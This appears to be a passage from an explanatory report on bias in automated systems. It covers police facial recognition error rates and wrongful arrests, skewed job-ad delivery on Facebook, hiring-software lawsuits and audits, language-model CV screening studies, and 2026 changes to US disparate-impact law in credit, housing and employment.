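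The laboratory used photos of 401 volunteers: actors, extras and police cadets. The gallery held about 180,000 custody photos, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men. When a volunteer's photo was in the gallery, the software ranked it first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The laboratory then ran 3,914 searches without the volunteer's photo in the gallery, so every candidate returned was the wrong person. The table shows how often those searches returned a candidate who scored above the threshold.

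| Threshold | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 20.9% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| White men | 8.4% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| *True matches found, all groups* | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 97.4% | 91.9% |

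At a threshold of 0.80, the rate for Black women was about 100 times the rate for white women. This ratio is imprecise because the test included only 60 Black women and the software made very few mistakes on white women. The gap is still too large to be due to chance. At 0.70 the ratio was only about 5, but far more searches for Black women went wrong. As with COMPAS, raising the threshold increased the ratio but reduced the mistakes in every group.

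The highest threshold, 0.90, eliminated false positives but missed more real matches. At that threshold, the software found 98% of the Asian volunteers who were in the gallery, 91% of the white volunteers and 87% of the Black volunteers.

The laboratory also estimated who would come up by mistake if police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. Black women account for 1% of arrests in the figures it used, and white men for 69%. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would be 9% of the top-ranked false candidates and white men 29%.

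These results come from tests with good photos and a gallery about a hundredth the size of the real one. Blurry camera stills or a larger gallery would change the rates, and the police have not said which threshold they use.

### Who knew, and what changed

Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report from internal documents that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the order a month later.

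That fall does not show how many criminals the police would have missed. Many of the lost results may have been false matches, or they may have been genuine matches that scored poorly because the probe was a dark or blurry still. The police would have needed to follow up a sample of the lost results to find out.

The data-protection regulator, the ICO, was not told about the bias for more than a year. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy commissioner said the office had heard about it only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The Home Office responded to the findings by pointing to its safeguards, which require a trained operator and an investigating officer to look at every match and police to find other evidence before they act. It had also bought a replacement algorithm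 from the French company Idemia for testing in 2026.

The Home Office also asked the police inspectorate to investigate, and the inspectorate published its report in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage, says the inspectors still found the algorithm more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Some investigators did not know that a match is only a lead. A week before the report, the government had promised new laws and an independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

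### The case that the best systems are fair

Vendors attribute the worst results to old software. Cognitec told the trade publication Biometric Update that the police were using version 5.5 when 5.9 was available, and that its upgrades had greatly reduced bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*).

The industry also cites a NIST study in which Grother and colleagues could not detect a difference in false positives between groups for several search algorithms, including ones from Idemia and NEC. SIA (2020), a trade association for security companies, concluded that this cast doubt on claims of inherent bias. NIST (2019) noted that the most equitable search algorithms were also among the most accurate.

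Police forces point to more recent tests of the products they chose. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) reports that the Idemia algorithm can be set to achieve high accuracy with no significant difference between groups. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that the NEC software used by London's Metropolitan Police produced no false positives at thresholds of 0.64 and above in a 2023 test. At 0.58 and below, it produced more false positives for Black volunteers than for others. Essex Police (2026) says that, in two studies of its live cameras, the software did not wrongly identify any group too often, though both studies found differences in how often it recognised people correctly.

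This evidence refutes the claim that all face recognition is heavily biased, but each result holds only for one version of the software at certain thresholds. A police force that lowers the threshold to get more leads can bring back the gap between groups. Small tests can also miss real gaps. In the Cognitec test at a threshold of 0.85, Black women had a false positive rate of 1.2% and white women had no false positives, but the laboratory could not rule out chance as the reason for the difference.

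In real use, the Metropolitan Police's live cameras produced 10 false alerts from 3.1 million images, and eight of the ten people were Black or from another ethnic minority, according to a news story in the AI Incident Database. False alerts were rare, but ten cases are too few to measure a disparity, and their ethnic mix also depends on who walked past the cameras.

### Wrongful arrests

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. They were looking for a man who had stolen watches from a shop in 2018. A face recognition search using a poor-quality still from the shop's camera had returned an old driving-licence photo of Williams.

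The software wrongly rated Williams's photo as a likely match. The police then put the photo in a line-up and showed the line-up to a security contractor, who had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft. She picked Williams, and the police treated her choice as confirmation. Her choice was weak evidence because she was judging the same resemblance to the man in the video that had led the software to select Williams.

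Detroit settled Robert Williams's wrongful-arrest lawsuit in June 2024 for $300,000. The agreement bars the city's police from arresting anyone on a face match alone, or on a match followed only by a photo line-up. It also requires training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour, and a review of cases since 2017 in which the police used face recognition to get an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the terms for four years.

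Better software would have made that match less likely, but an ordinary check could have stopped the arrest. The same is true of the arrest of Porcha Woodruff, whom police held for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* notes that the suspect in the surveillance footage was not pregnant.

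Looking at the two photos again is often not enough. Grother points out that people are bad at comparing strangers' faces, especially when tired, hurried or untrained, and that good algorithms do it much better. An officer who reviews a candidate list also sees only faces that the software picked for their likeness to the suspect. Phone records, receipts or an alibi are better checks because they don't depend on what the suspect looks like.

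More cases reached the courts in 2026. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) describes how US marshals arrested a 50-year-old Tennessee woman named Lipps at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was babysitting. She is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million. Her complaint alleges that the police treated a face recognition match as sufficient grounds for arrest and had no evidence to corroborate it (McConvey, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, 2026). A lawsuit in Reno, Nevada, concerns an arrest in which police relied on a match from a private security system. Burt's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (2026) reports that the city's liability depends on how it trained its officers.

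The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026, and CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) put the number at over a dozen in June. Williams and Woodruff are both Black, but known cases are not enough to measure how much more often Black people face this risk. That would also require the number of searches police ran for people of each race and the number of wrongful arrests that never became public.

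British forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database by November 2025, according to Wilding and Boffey. The inspectors later found a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action, so the lack of reported wrongful arrests does not mean the checks always worked.

A detective in Florence, Kentucky, had Alain Vizcay Osorio arrested for cheque fraud in 2024, allegedly on a face recognition match alone. According to his complaint, the police department's policy already treated such matches only as leads. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge let his lawsuit proceed, as reported in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge wrote that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing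 more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and refused at this stage to give the detective the immunity that often protects police officers from such claims.

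## Hiring software and job advertisements

Software can affect who sees a vacancy, how applicants rank and who reaches the shortlist, while the employer usually makes the final choice. Surveys mentioned in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) suggest that more than 80% of US employers use AI tools in hiring. Unlike a person wrongly arrested after a face match, someone who never sees a job advertisement, or whose CV ends up 400th on a ranked list, usually doesn't know that something has gone wrong.

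Small differences at each stage of hiring multiply. If women pass each of four stages at 90% of the rate for men, every stage satisfies the four-fifths rule, but employers hire women at only 0.9⁴, or 66%, of the rate for men.

### Who sees the advertisement

An employer that advertises on Facebook sets a budget and describes the people it wants to reach. Each time one of those people opens the site, Facebook holds an automatic auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person. The advertisement with the highest total value wins:

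total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the platform's prediction of how likely a person is to click or take another action the advertiser wants. Suppose an employer bids $2 a click, and the platform predicts that 3% of men and 2% of women will click. Leaving quality aside, the advertisement is worth 6 cents when shown to a man and 4 cents when shown to a woman. If the best rival advertisement is worth 5 cents, the employer wins every auction for a man and loses every auction for a woman. Real predictions vary from person to person, so the result is rarely this extreme. The employer may not notice the skew towards men, which it never requested.

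In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on Facebook advertisements to measure this effect. They advertised eleven kinds of job to the same audience, at the same time and with the same bidding strategy. Each job's advertisement had five versions with different pictures. Facebook does not report viewers' race, so the researchers built their audience from voter records in a way that let them infer race from a viewer's location.

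The five advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience that was more than 90% male and more than 70% white. Those for janitor jobs reached an audience that was more than 65% female and more than 75% Black. In the most extreme cases, women made up 85% of the audience for supermarket cashier advertisements, and Black users made up 75% of the audience for taxi job advertisements.

The skew probably arose because Facebook's software automatically classified the pictures and predicted who would be interested. Users' reactions did not seem to be the main cause, because the skew was there from the start of each campaign. The researchers also made pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square and could not react to the image. Across the whole US audience, ads with invisible pictures of stereotypically male subjects still reached audiences that were about 60% men, compared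 with about 45% for the stereotypically female ones.

Piotr Sapiezynski, who worked on the study, said in AlgorithmWatch's *Automated discrimination* that the mechanism is "inherently conservative" because it predicts that the past will repeat. If women rarely see advertisements for lumber jobs, they have few chances to click on one and change the prediction.

An advertiser's budget also affects who sees an advertisement. Identical advertisements reached audiences that were more than 55% male on very low budgets and less than 45% male on high ones. Other advertisers pay more to reach women, so an employer with a small budget loses more of those auctions. This cannot explain why the audience differed between jobs, since all the job advertisements faced the same competition.

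### Testing whether qualifications explain the skew

Facebook could argue that more men than women are qualified for lumber work. US law allows a job advertiser to favour people with the necessary qualifications, so showing an ad to a skewed audience is not always unlawful.

*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) compared advertisements for pairs of jobs that need similar skills but employ different proportions of men and women. One pair was for delivery drivers at the pizza chain Domino's, where 98% of drivers were men, and at the grocery service Instacart, where more than half were women. The other pairs were for software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and for sales staff at a car dealer and a jeweller. If a platform delivers advertisements based only on qualifications, both advertisements in a pair should reach about the same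 share of women.

The researchers ran each pair on Facebook and LinkedIn in February 2021, three times per platform with different audiences. On Facebook, the shares of women differed significantly in all nine comparisons. More men saw the Domino's advertisement, for example, and more women saw Netflix's.

On LinkedIn, only one of the nine differences was statistically significant, and barely so. With nine tests at the usual 5% level, chance would produce at least one such result about 37% of the time. In one LinkedIn test, among viewers whose sex the researchers could infer, women made up 49% of those who saw the Domino's advertisement and 54% of those who saw Instacart's. A gap that large would arise by chance about 11% of the time. LinkedIn's samples were small and could hide a modest skew, but a skew as large as Facebook's is unlikely.

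The researchers had asked both platforms to find people likely to act on the advertisement, so Facebook might attribute the gaps to that request. When they instead asked Facebook to reach as many people as possible, the gaps shrank but remained significant in seven of nine comparisons. The test controls for qualifications but not for interest. Women may be more interested in working for Instacart, but a woman who would have applied to Domino's still loses the chance to see the job.

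### Meta's settlement and its effect on job advertisements

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's owner, over housing advertisements and settled the case the same day. The department alleged disparate treatment and disparate impact. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act. It also agreed to drop a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing audience, and to build a system that would narrow racial and sex differences in who saw housing advertisements. The settlement does not cover job advertisements, but Meta voluntarily extended the system to advertisements for employment and credit.

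The system compares the people who have seen an advertisement with the people who could have seen it, then raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to bring the two groups closer in makeup. The settlement measures the remaining difference as a "variance", the share of showings that would have to move from one group to another to eliminate it. If men make up 50% of the eligible audience but get 40% of the showings, the variance is 10%. Among housing advertisements with at least 1,000 showings, 91.7% must have a variance of 10% or less for sex, and 81% must meet the same limit for race, which Meta estimates with BISG.

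Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) switched on Meta's system for reducing discrimination in ad delivery by labelling ordinary advertisements as housing advertisements (*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*). In all 18 tests by race, the variance was above 10% without the label and below 10% with it.

The employment label was much less effective. The researchers used a hair-product advertisement that Facebook tends to show to Black women, and estimated that 42% of the eligible audience was Black.

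| Label on the advertisement | Showings to Black users |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

This was one advertisement for a fictitious job, repeated with three audiences. But it suggests that Meta corrects job advertisements less strictly than the housing advertisements that a court can check.

Even for housing, the measure has a weakness: it counts showings rather than people, so an advertisement shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. In the researchers' tests, the system also reduced the number of people each advertisement reached by about 10% and raised the cost of reaching them by 12%. Some of the improvement in balance came from showing the advertisement to fewer people in both groups. In the same tests, dividing the advertiser's budget between groups reached more people in every group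 at a lower cost. According to *Into the Unknown* (2026), Meta's system works only on Meta's platforms, so advertisers elsewhere would need a method like this one.

### The Dutch and French decisions

European equality bodies have decided that Meta discriminated in job advertisements, which goes further than the US settlement. In an earlier test in Britain by the campaign group Global Witness, 96% of the people shown an advertisement for mechanics were men. Global Witness and local organisations then brought complaints in other countries.

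On February 18, 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had indirectly discriminated by sex in showing job advertisements to Dutch users. Dotto reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that the institute found Facebook showed "typically female professions" mainly to women. The institute held that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm. Meta had failed to show that the algorithm did not discriminate, which mattered because outsiders cannot inspect it.

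France's Défenseur des Droits ruled on October 10, 2025, that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory. It recommended that Meta make its job advertising non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to respond (HRD, *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*). Meta rejected the decision (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025).

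### Amazon's abandoned CV model

The best-known biased screening software was also among the least used. Reuters reported in October 2018 that an Amazon team had been building machine-learning models since 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The team trained them on ten years of CVs, most of them from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral.

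Amazon's models gave lower ratings to CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and to graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers edited the models to treat those terms neutrally but could not be sure that the models would not use other proxies for gender. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017.

People familiar with the project told Reuters that recruiters had looked at the recommendations from Amazon's model but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates. The case is good evidence of how a model can learn bias from a mostly male record, but neither account shows that the model kept any applicant from getting a job. Amazon published no figures on the size of the bias.

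### Mobley v. Workday

In 2023, Derek Mobley filed the main lawsuit over deployed screening software against Workday, which sells personnel software to large employers. He says employers using Workday's tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs. The plaintiffs allege that the software discriminates against Black applicants, women, disabled people and people over 40.

Workday denies the claims. It says its tools do not make hiring decisions, that they look "only at job qualifications", and that it tests them for harm to protected groups. No court has decided whether the software discriminates.

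The case against Workday has survived several attempts to end it. On June 22, 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled that California's discrimination law can apply to Workday even when the applicant and the job are outside California, because the company allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She also let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that the software uses proxies for disability, such as gaps in employment history. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure to add it.

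The claim about employment gaps shows why it is an incomplete defence to say that the software considers only qualifications. An employer may see an unbroken work history as a qualification, but a person who missed a year of work through illness doesn't have one. The plaintiffs would still have to show that the software penalises such gaps.

Mobley's rejections cannot prove bias by themselves. If 200 equally qualified people apply for each job and the employer picks one at random, someone who applies for 100 jobs has a 61% chance of being rejected for all of them. The plaintiffs need rejection rates for large groups of applicants, which only Workday and its customers have.

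In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed people with age claims against Workday to proceed together. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 15,000 applicants are now involved. On November 10, 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the group, which would require them to sue individually. The court has scheduled a hearing for March 9, 2027.

### Language models as CV screeners

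Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can rate a CV against a job description without training on an employer's records. Researchers usually check them for bias with a form of paired testing, in which only the name on the CV changes.

*Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested how five models scored about 361,000 invented CVs. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, but Black men lower scores than comparable white men. The researchers estimated that these differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by 1 to 3 percentage points. *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (Rozado, 2025) tested how 22 models chose between a man and a woman for jobs in 70 occupations. Rozado swapped the names so that both sexes had the same CVs, and the models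 picked the woman 57% of the time. They also tended to favour whichever candidate came first in the prompt.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added realistic details to the instructions given to language models screening job candidates. These included a company's name, its description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. Telling the models not to discriminate did not reliably prevent this.

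A 2024 study by Wilson and Caliskan found the opposite racial pattern. The models they tested, which rank CVs by how closely the text matches a job description, favoured white-sounding names in 85% of comparisons. The direction of the bias evidently depends on the model and the task, so an employer cannot assume that a result for one tool applies to its own.

Many of the tested models were commercial products that an employer could have used. But the researchers wrote the instructions, and none of these studies tested a hiring system that an employer had set up. Developers have also since released newer models. The studies show what can go wrong but don't measure how often real applicants lose out.

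Human review may not do much to correct biased AI recommendations. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose job candidates with and without advice from a simulated AI. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no advice or unbiased advice. When the advice favoured one race, they followed it in up to 90% of cases.

ICO's *Fairness, bias and discrimination* describes a chat-based assessment that an employer used to rate candidates green, amber or red. The regulator found no evidence that the employer regularly checked the ratings for bias or tracked how often staff offered jobs to people rated red. Other employers ran trials before using their tools and reviewed the results for bias every month.

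### Barcelona: equal hiring and unequal shortlists

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) is an audit that followed real candidates from registration to hiring at Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency. It examined about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies from September 2017 to September 2022. Galdón-Clavell works for the audit firm Eticas.

When an employer sends the agency a vacancy, a staff member turns the requirements into filters and keywords. TalentClue, a commercial platform, then searches the candidate database and returns a list of profiles. The staff member reviews them and sends the employer a shortlist. TalentClue lets staff filter by sex and age, but the agency keeps no record of which filters they use. The company does not disclose how the platform matches and ranks people, so it is unclear whether it uses a learned model or fixed rules.

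Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a selection ratio of about 0.93. The difference was not statistically significant. The shortlists differed when the audit separated the vacancies by pay and hours.

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Selection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
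| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Overall totals can hide such gaps when men and women are considered for different jobs. Suppose an agency considers 700 of 1,000 women and 300 of 1,000 men for low-paid jobs, and shortlists 12% of each group. It considers everyone else for better-paid jobs, and shortlists 7% of the women and 9% of the men. Women seem to do slightly better overall, with 105 shortlisted compared with 99 men, but their selection ratio for the better-paid jobs is only 0.78.

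In Barcelona's records, the vacancies matched to women also had a lower average minimum salary (€16,492) than those matched to men (€17,639). Women's vacancies paid less in 15 of 20 sectors, so the gap does not come only from women and men working in different industries.

The data did not include skills or work experience, so the audit cannot show whether the platform, the staff or the candidates' backgrounds caused the differences. Education may have contributed. The agency shortlisted people with higher qualifications about 40% less often than high-school graduates, perhaps because many vacancies were for junior jobs. Women made up 58% to 62% of several of the more educated groups, so a preference for less qualified candidates would disadvantage women more often than men, even if nobody considered sex.

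The equal hiring figure is also less reassuring than it seems, because Barcelona Activa's hiring records are probably incomplete. It does not systematically track what employers do with its shortlists. The records also contain nobody aged 55 or over, although that group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. Either the service failed to reach older people or someone removed them from the data.

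The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022, while the overall rate fell from about 18% to 9%. Halving both sexes' rates would have reduced the gap only to about 3.3 points, so the lower rates explain only part of the change. Because the results changed this much, an audit in either year would not have accurately described the other.

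### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit must report selection ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. It does not have to cover age or disability, separate high-paid jobs from low-paid ones, or examine what recruiters do before and after the software runs.

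Galdón-Clavell's argument that an audit of this kind would have cleared Barcelona's system is only partly right. The New York law covers the tool's selections, not final hires, so an auditor might have noticed a difference in shortlisting. But the law would not have required the auditor to find the 0.786 ratio for mid-salary jobs or the 0.758 ratio for full-time ones. The Barcelona figures therefore support the argument that a single ratio for each group is not enough.

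Few employers have published even that much. A 2024 study by Wright and colleagues, which Galdón-Clavell cites, found that only 5% of 391 employers had posted an audit. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so outsiders cannot tell whether those without a posted audit are breaking the law or have concluded that it does not apply.

Of the audits that employers posted, 96% reported ratios above 0.8. This is weak evidence about hiring software in general, because an employer with a bad result has a reason to stop using the tool or withhold the audit. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and 30 get a ratio below 0.8. If 24 of the 70 with good results publish, but only 1 of the 30 with bad results does, 96% of the published audits will have good results.

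The city has done little to find the missing audits. According to Mills, the state comptroller reported in December 2025 that enforcement had been "ineffective" from July 2023 to June 2025. The city had misrouted complaints and only superficially checked the audits employers posted. The responsible city agency has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. Fines can reach $1,500 for each repeated violation, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

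## What the law requires, and how it is being enforced

New York City makes employers publish selection ratios but does not set a minimum. Discrimination law determines whether a gap between groups is unlawful. In the United States, federal agencies spent 2026 withdrawing from disparate impact, the doctrine that covers most gaps caused by models. European law still covers such gaps, but people who suspect a gap can rarely get the evidence to prove it.

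### A mortgage model in an American court

Suppose the only inputs to a mortgage lender's model are how long applicants have lived at their address and how long they have held their job. The lender approves 70% of white applicants and 52% of Black applicants, a selection ratio of 0.74. The lender refuses Denise, a Black nurse with a steady job who has just moved house. She sues under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans.

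Denise first has to identify the practice that causes the gap. The lender must send her a letter giving reasons for refusing her, so she may learn that her recent move counted against her. But the letter may leave out the real reason, as some of Earnest's letters allegedly could.

Denise then has to show that this practice disproportionately hurts Black applicants. Public mortgage records include applicants' race and the lender's decisions, but not the model's scores. Only the lender can run the model without the address input to find out how much of the disparity comes from it. If she had wanted a car loan, she would also have had to estimate the other applicants' race.

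The lender will argue that people who stay longer at one address repay more often. If that is true, it is a serious business justification. Denise needs repayment records to contest it, and those records cover only the people the lender approved.

She can still win by showing that another model would serve the lender about as well with a smaller gap. Suppose time at an address and time in a job each have a correlation of 0.30 with repayment, and a correlation of 0.8 with each other. Black applicants average 0.8 standard deviations less time at an address than white applicants, but only 0.1 standard deviations less time in a job. The table compares three versions of the model, each with a threshold that approves 70% of white applicants.

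| Inputs | Correlation with repayment | Black applicants approved | Selection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address and job | 0.32 | 52.0% | 0.74 |
| Address only | 0.30 | 39.1% | 0.56 |
| Job only | 0.30 | 66.4% | 0.95 |

The model that uses only time in the job predicts almost as well as the original and nearly closes the gap. To find that model, Denise's expert would need every applicant's inputs and race, and the repayment records. A court will usually order the lender to hand these over only after her case survives a motion to dismiss. The SafeRent plaintiffs got past that stage but settled before the score was tested at trial.

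### The same model under European law

In Europe, Denise would claim indirect discrimination. Sargeant and Magnusson set out the test in British law, which follows broadly the same principles as EU law. She must show that a rule applied to everyone puts Black people at a particular disadvantage. She does not have to prove why the rule has this effect, or that it harms every Black applicant.

The lender must then show that using the address is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. This helps Denise because the lender has the data and must explain why the job-only model would not be enough.

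Denise still needs enough evidence for a court to presume discrimination, and that evidence is harder to find in the EU than in the United States. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of data on ethnicity, so the lender itself may never have measured the gap between ethnic groups. Denise would also have no public records comparable to the American ones on mortgages.

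Xenidis (2025), in *Legal Protection Against Algorithmic Discrimination in Europe*, points out that EU equality directives do not cover discrimination based on age, disability, religion or sexual orientation when people buy goods and services. A claimant refused a loan because of age has to rely on national law, and Finland's was broad enough to cover the Svea Ekonomi customer.

Intent matters less in Britain than in the United States. British courts treat an input that corresponds exactly to a protected trait as if it were the trait, so a rule about pregnancy is direct sex discrimination even if nobody meant harm. Time at an address is only loosely related to race, so Denise could not use this argument.

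### The consumer bureau's new credit rule

President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to stop using disparate impact wherever the law allowed. A year later, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rewrote the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Since 1977 the regulation had said that Congress intended an "effects test" for credit. The new text, in force since July 21, 2026, says the act provides no such test.

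The bureau now reads the act as prohibiting a neutral input only if someone designed or applied it as a proxy to favour or disadvantage a group. When a model learns a proxy from old records, usually no one has chosen it for that purpose. A car lender could discover that its address input causes a racial gap, keep the input because it predicts repayment, and still comply.

The bureau received about 64,500 comments and acknowledged that most opposed the change, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). Industry commenters and some policy groups supported it.

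The legal dispute is mainly about the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex and other traits. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argues in *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) that this phrase concerns the lender's reasons, not the results. The main employment and housing laws add a clause about results. Employers, for example, may not "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status because of race. The Supreme Court relied on such clauses when it recognised disparate-impact liability under those laws. The credit act has no such clause.

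NCLC, a consumer-law group that opposes the rule, replies that Congress modelled the credit act on the Supreme Court's 1971 employment ruling, as a Senate report from the time shows. Congress has also amended the act several times since without removing the effects test.

The missing clause weakens the opponents' case. But the Office of Legal Counsel itself told the bureau in 2018 that the effects test was a reasonable reading of the act. It says it must now look for the single best reading, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that courts should no longer defer to an agency's interpretation just because it is reasonable. That ruling also means judges do not have to accept the bureau's new reading.

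Fair housing groups challenged the rule in federal court in Washington, D.C., on May 27 (Casey, 2026, *Fair housing groups file lawsuit arguing a federal rule change removes protections*). They argue that it contradicts the act, that 32 days was too short for public comment and that the bureau's acting director had no authority to issue it. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, so it took effect on schedule.

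The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed a second suit in Massachusetts on October 29. They also object to new limits on programmes that lend to disadvantaged groups, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from NCLC, which represents the plaintiffs.

### The argument about race-conscious choices

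In August the FTC, the federal consumer-protection agency, voted 2–0 to stop bringing disparate-impact claims. It will still pursue lenders that discriminate on purpose. It also loosened some obligations in three earlier settlements involving car dealers.

The *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* makes the fullest case against disparate-impact doctrine. It argues that almost every policy affects some groups more than others, so firms can reliably protect themselves only by balancing their results by race. The government, it argues, would then be pushing firms into the discrimination that the law forbids. It quotes Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote in 2009 that disparate-impact rules "place a racial thumb on the scales".

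The statement also cites the legal scholar Gail Heriot. She offered $10,000 to the favourite charity of anyone who could name a job qualification that had mattered in a real case and had no disparate impact on any group. Nobody had claimed the money when she wrote about it.

Heriot's challenge shows that gaps are widespread, but a lender can defend an input that predicts repayment and loses only if a claimant finds a good substitute. Denise's lender could close most of its gap by dropping the address input, without looking at anyone's race.

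The critics have a stronger argument about uncertainty. Without an official limit on gaps between groups, a cautious firm may aim for equal numbers to avoid a lawsuit. Testing also costs money. The Office of Legal Counsel cites a statement from a Chamber of Commerce lawsuit that one regulator's interpretation could cost a company more than $1 million a year.

The FTC adds that investigators can uncover hidden motives without the disparate-impact test. That may be true when a manager invents an excuse for refusing someone, but a learned model has no motive, and its builders may not know which inputs act as proxies for protected traits.

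### Housing and employment law

Federal agencies have less power over disparate impact in housing because the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers it. HUD (2026), the federal housing department, proposed in January to remove its 2013 regulation on disparate impact. This would take away the department's instructions for proving a claim but would not overturn the court's ruling, so Denise could still sue.

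In employment, Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute, but the EEOC has stopped investigating complaints based on it. Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal objected that employers increasingly use AI tools that can contain "inherent biases", according to *The Death of Disparate Impact* by the law firm Epstein Becker Green.

The Justice Department went further in June. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) accepts liability only for practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. It also says an employer needs to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. An input that predicts performance even slightly would probably pass that test.

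The opinion does not change the statute or bind the courts. The law firm Arnall Golden Gregory writes in *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate-Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional* that private claims remain available, so *Mobley v. Workday* can continue. But workers have lost the help of an agency that could demand an employer's records before a lawsuit.

### The states and New Jersey's rule

For car loans, credit cards and personal loans, the remaining protection against unintended discrimination comes mostly from the states. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that disparate impact can still break state law, and Maryland strengthened its housing law in May 2026. In September, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance saying they would keep enforcing civil rights protections (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

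New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule in December 2025. It covers employment, housing, home lending and other areas, and state officials have said its provisions on automated decisions apply to lenders.

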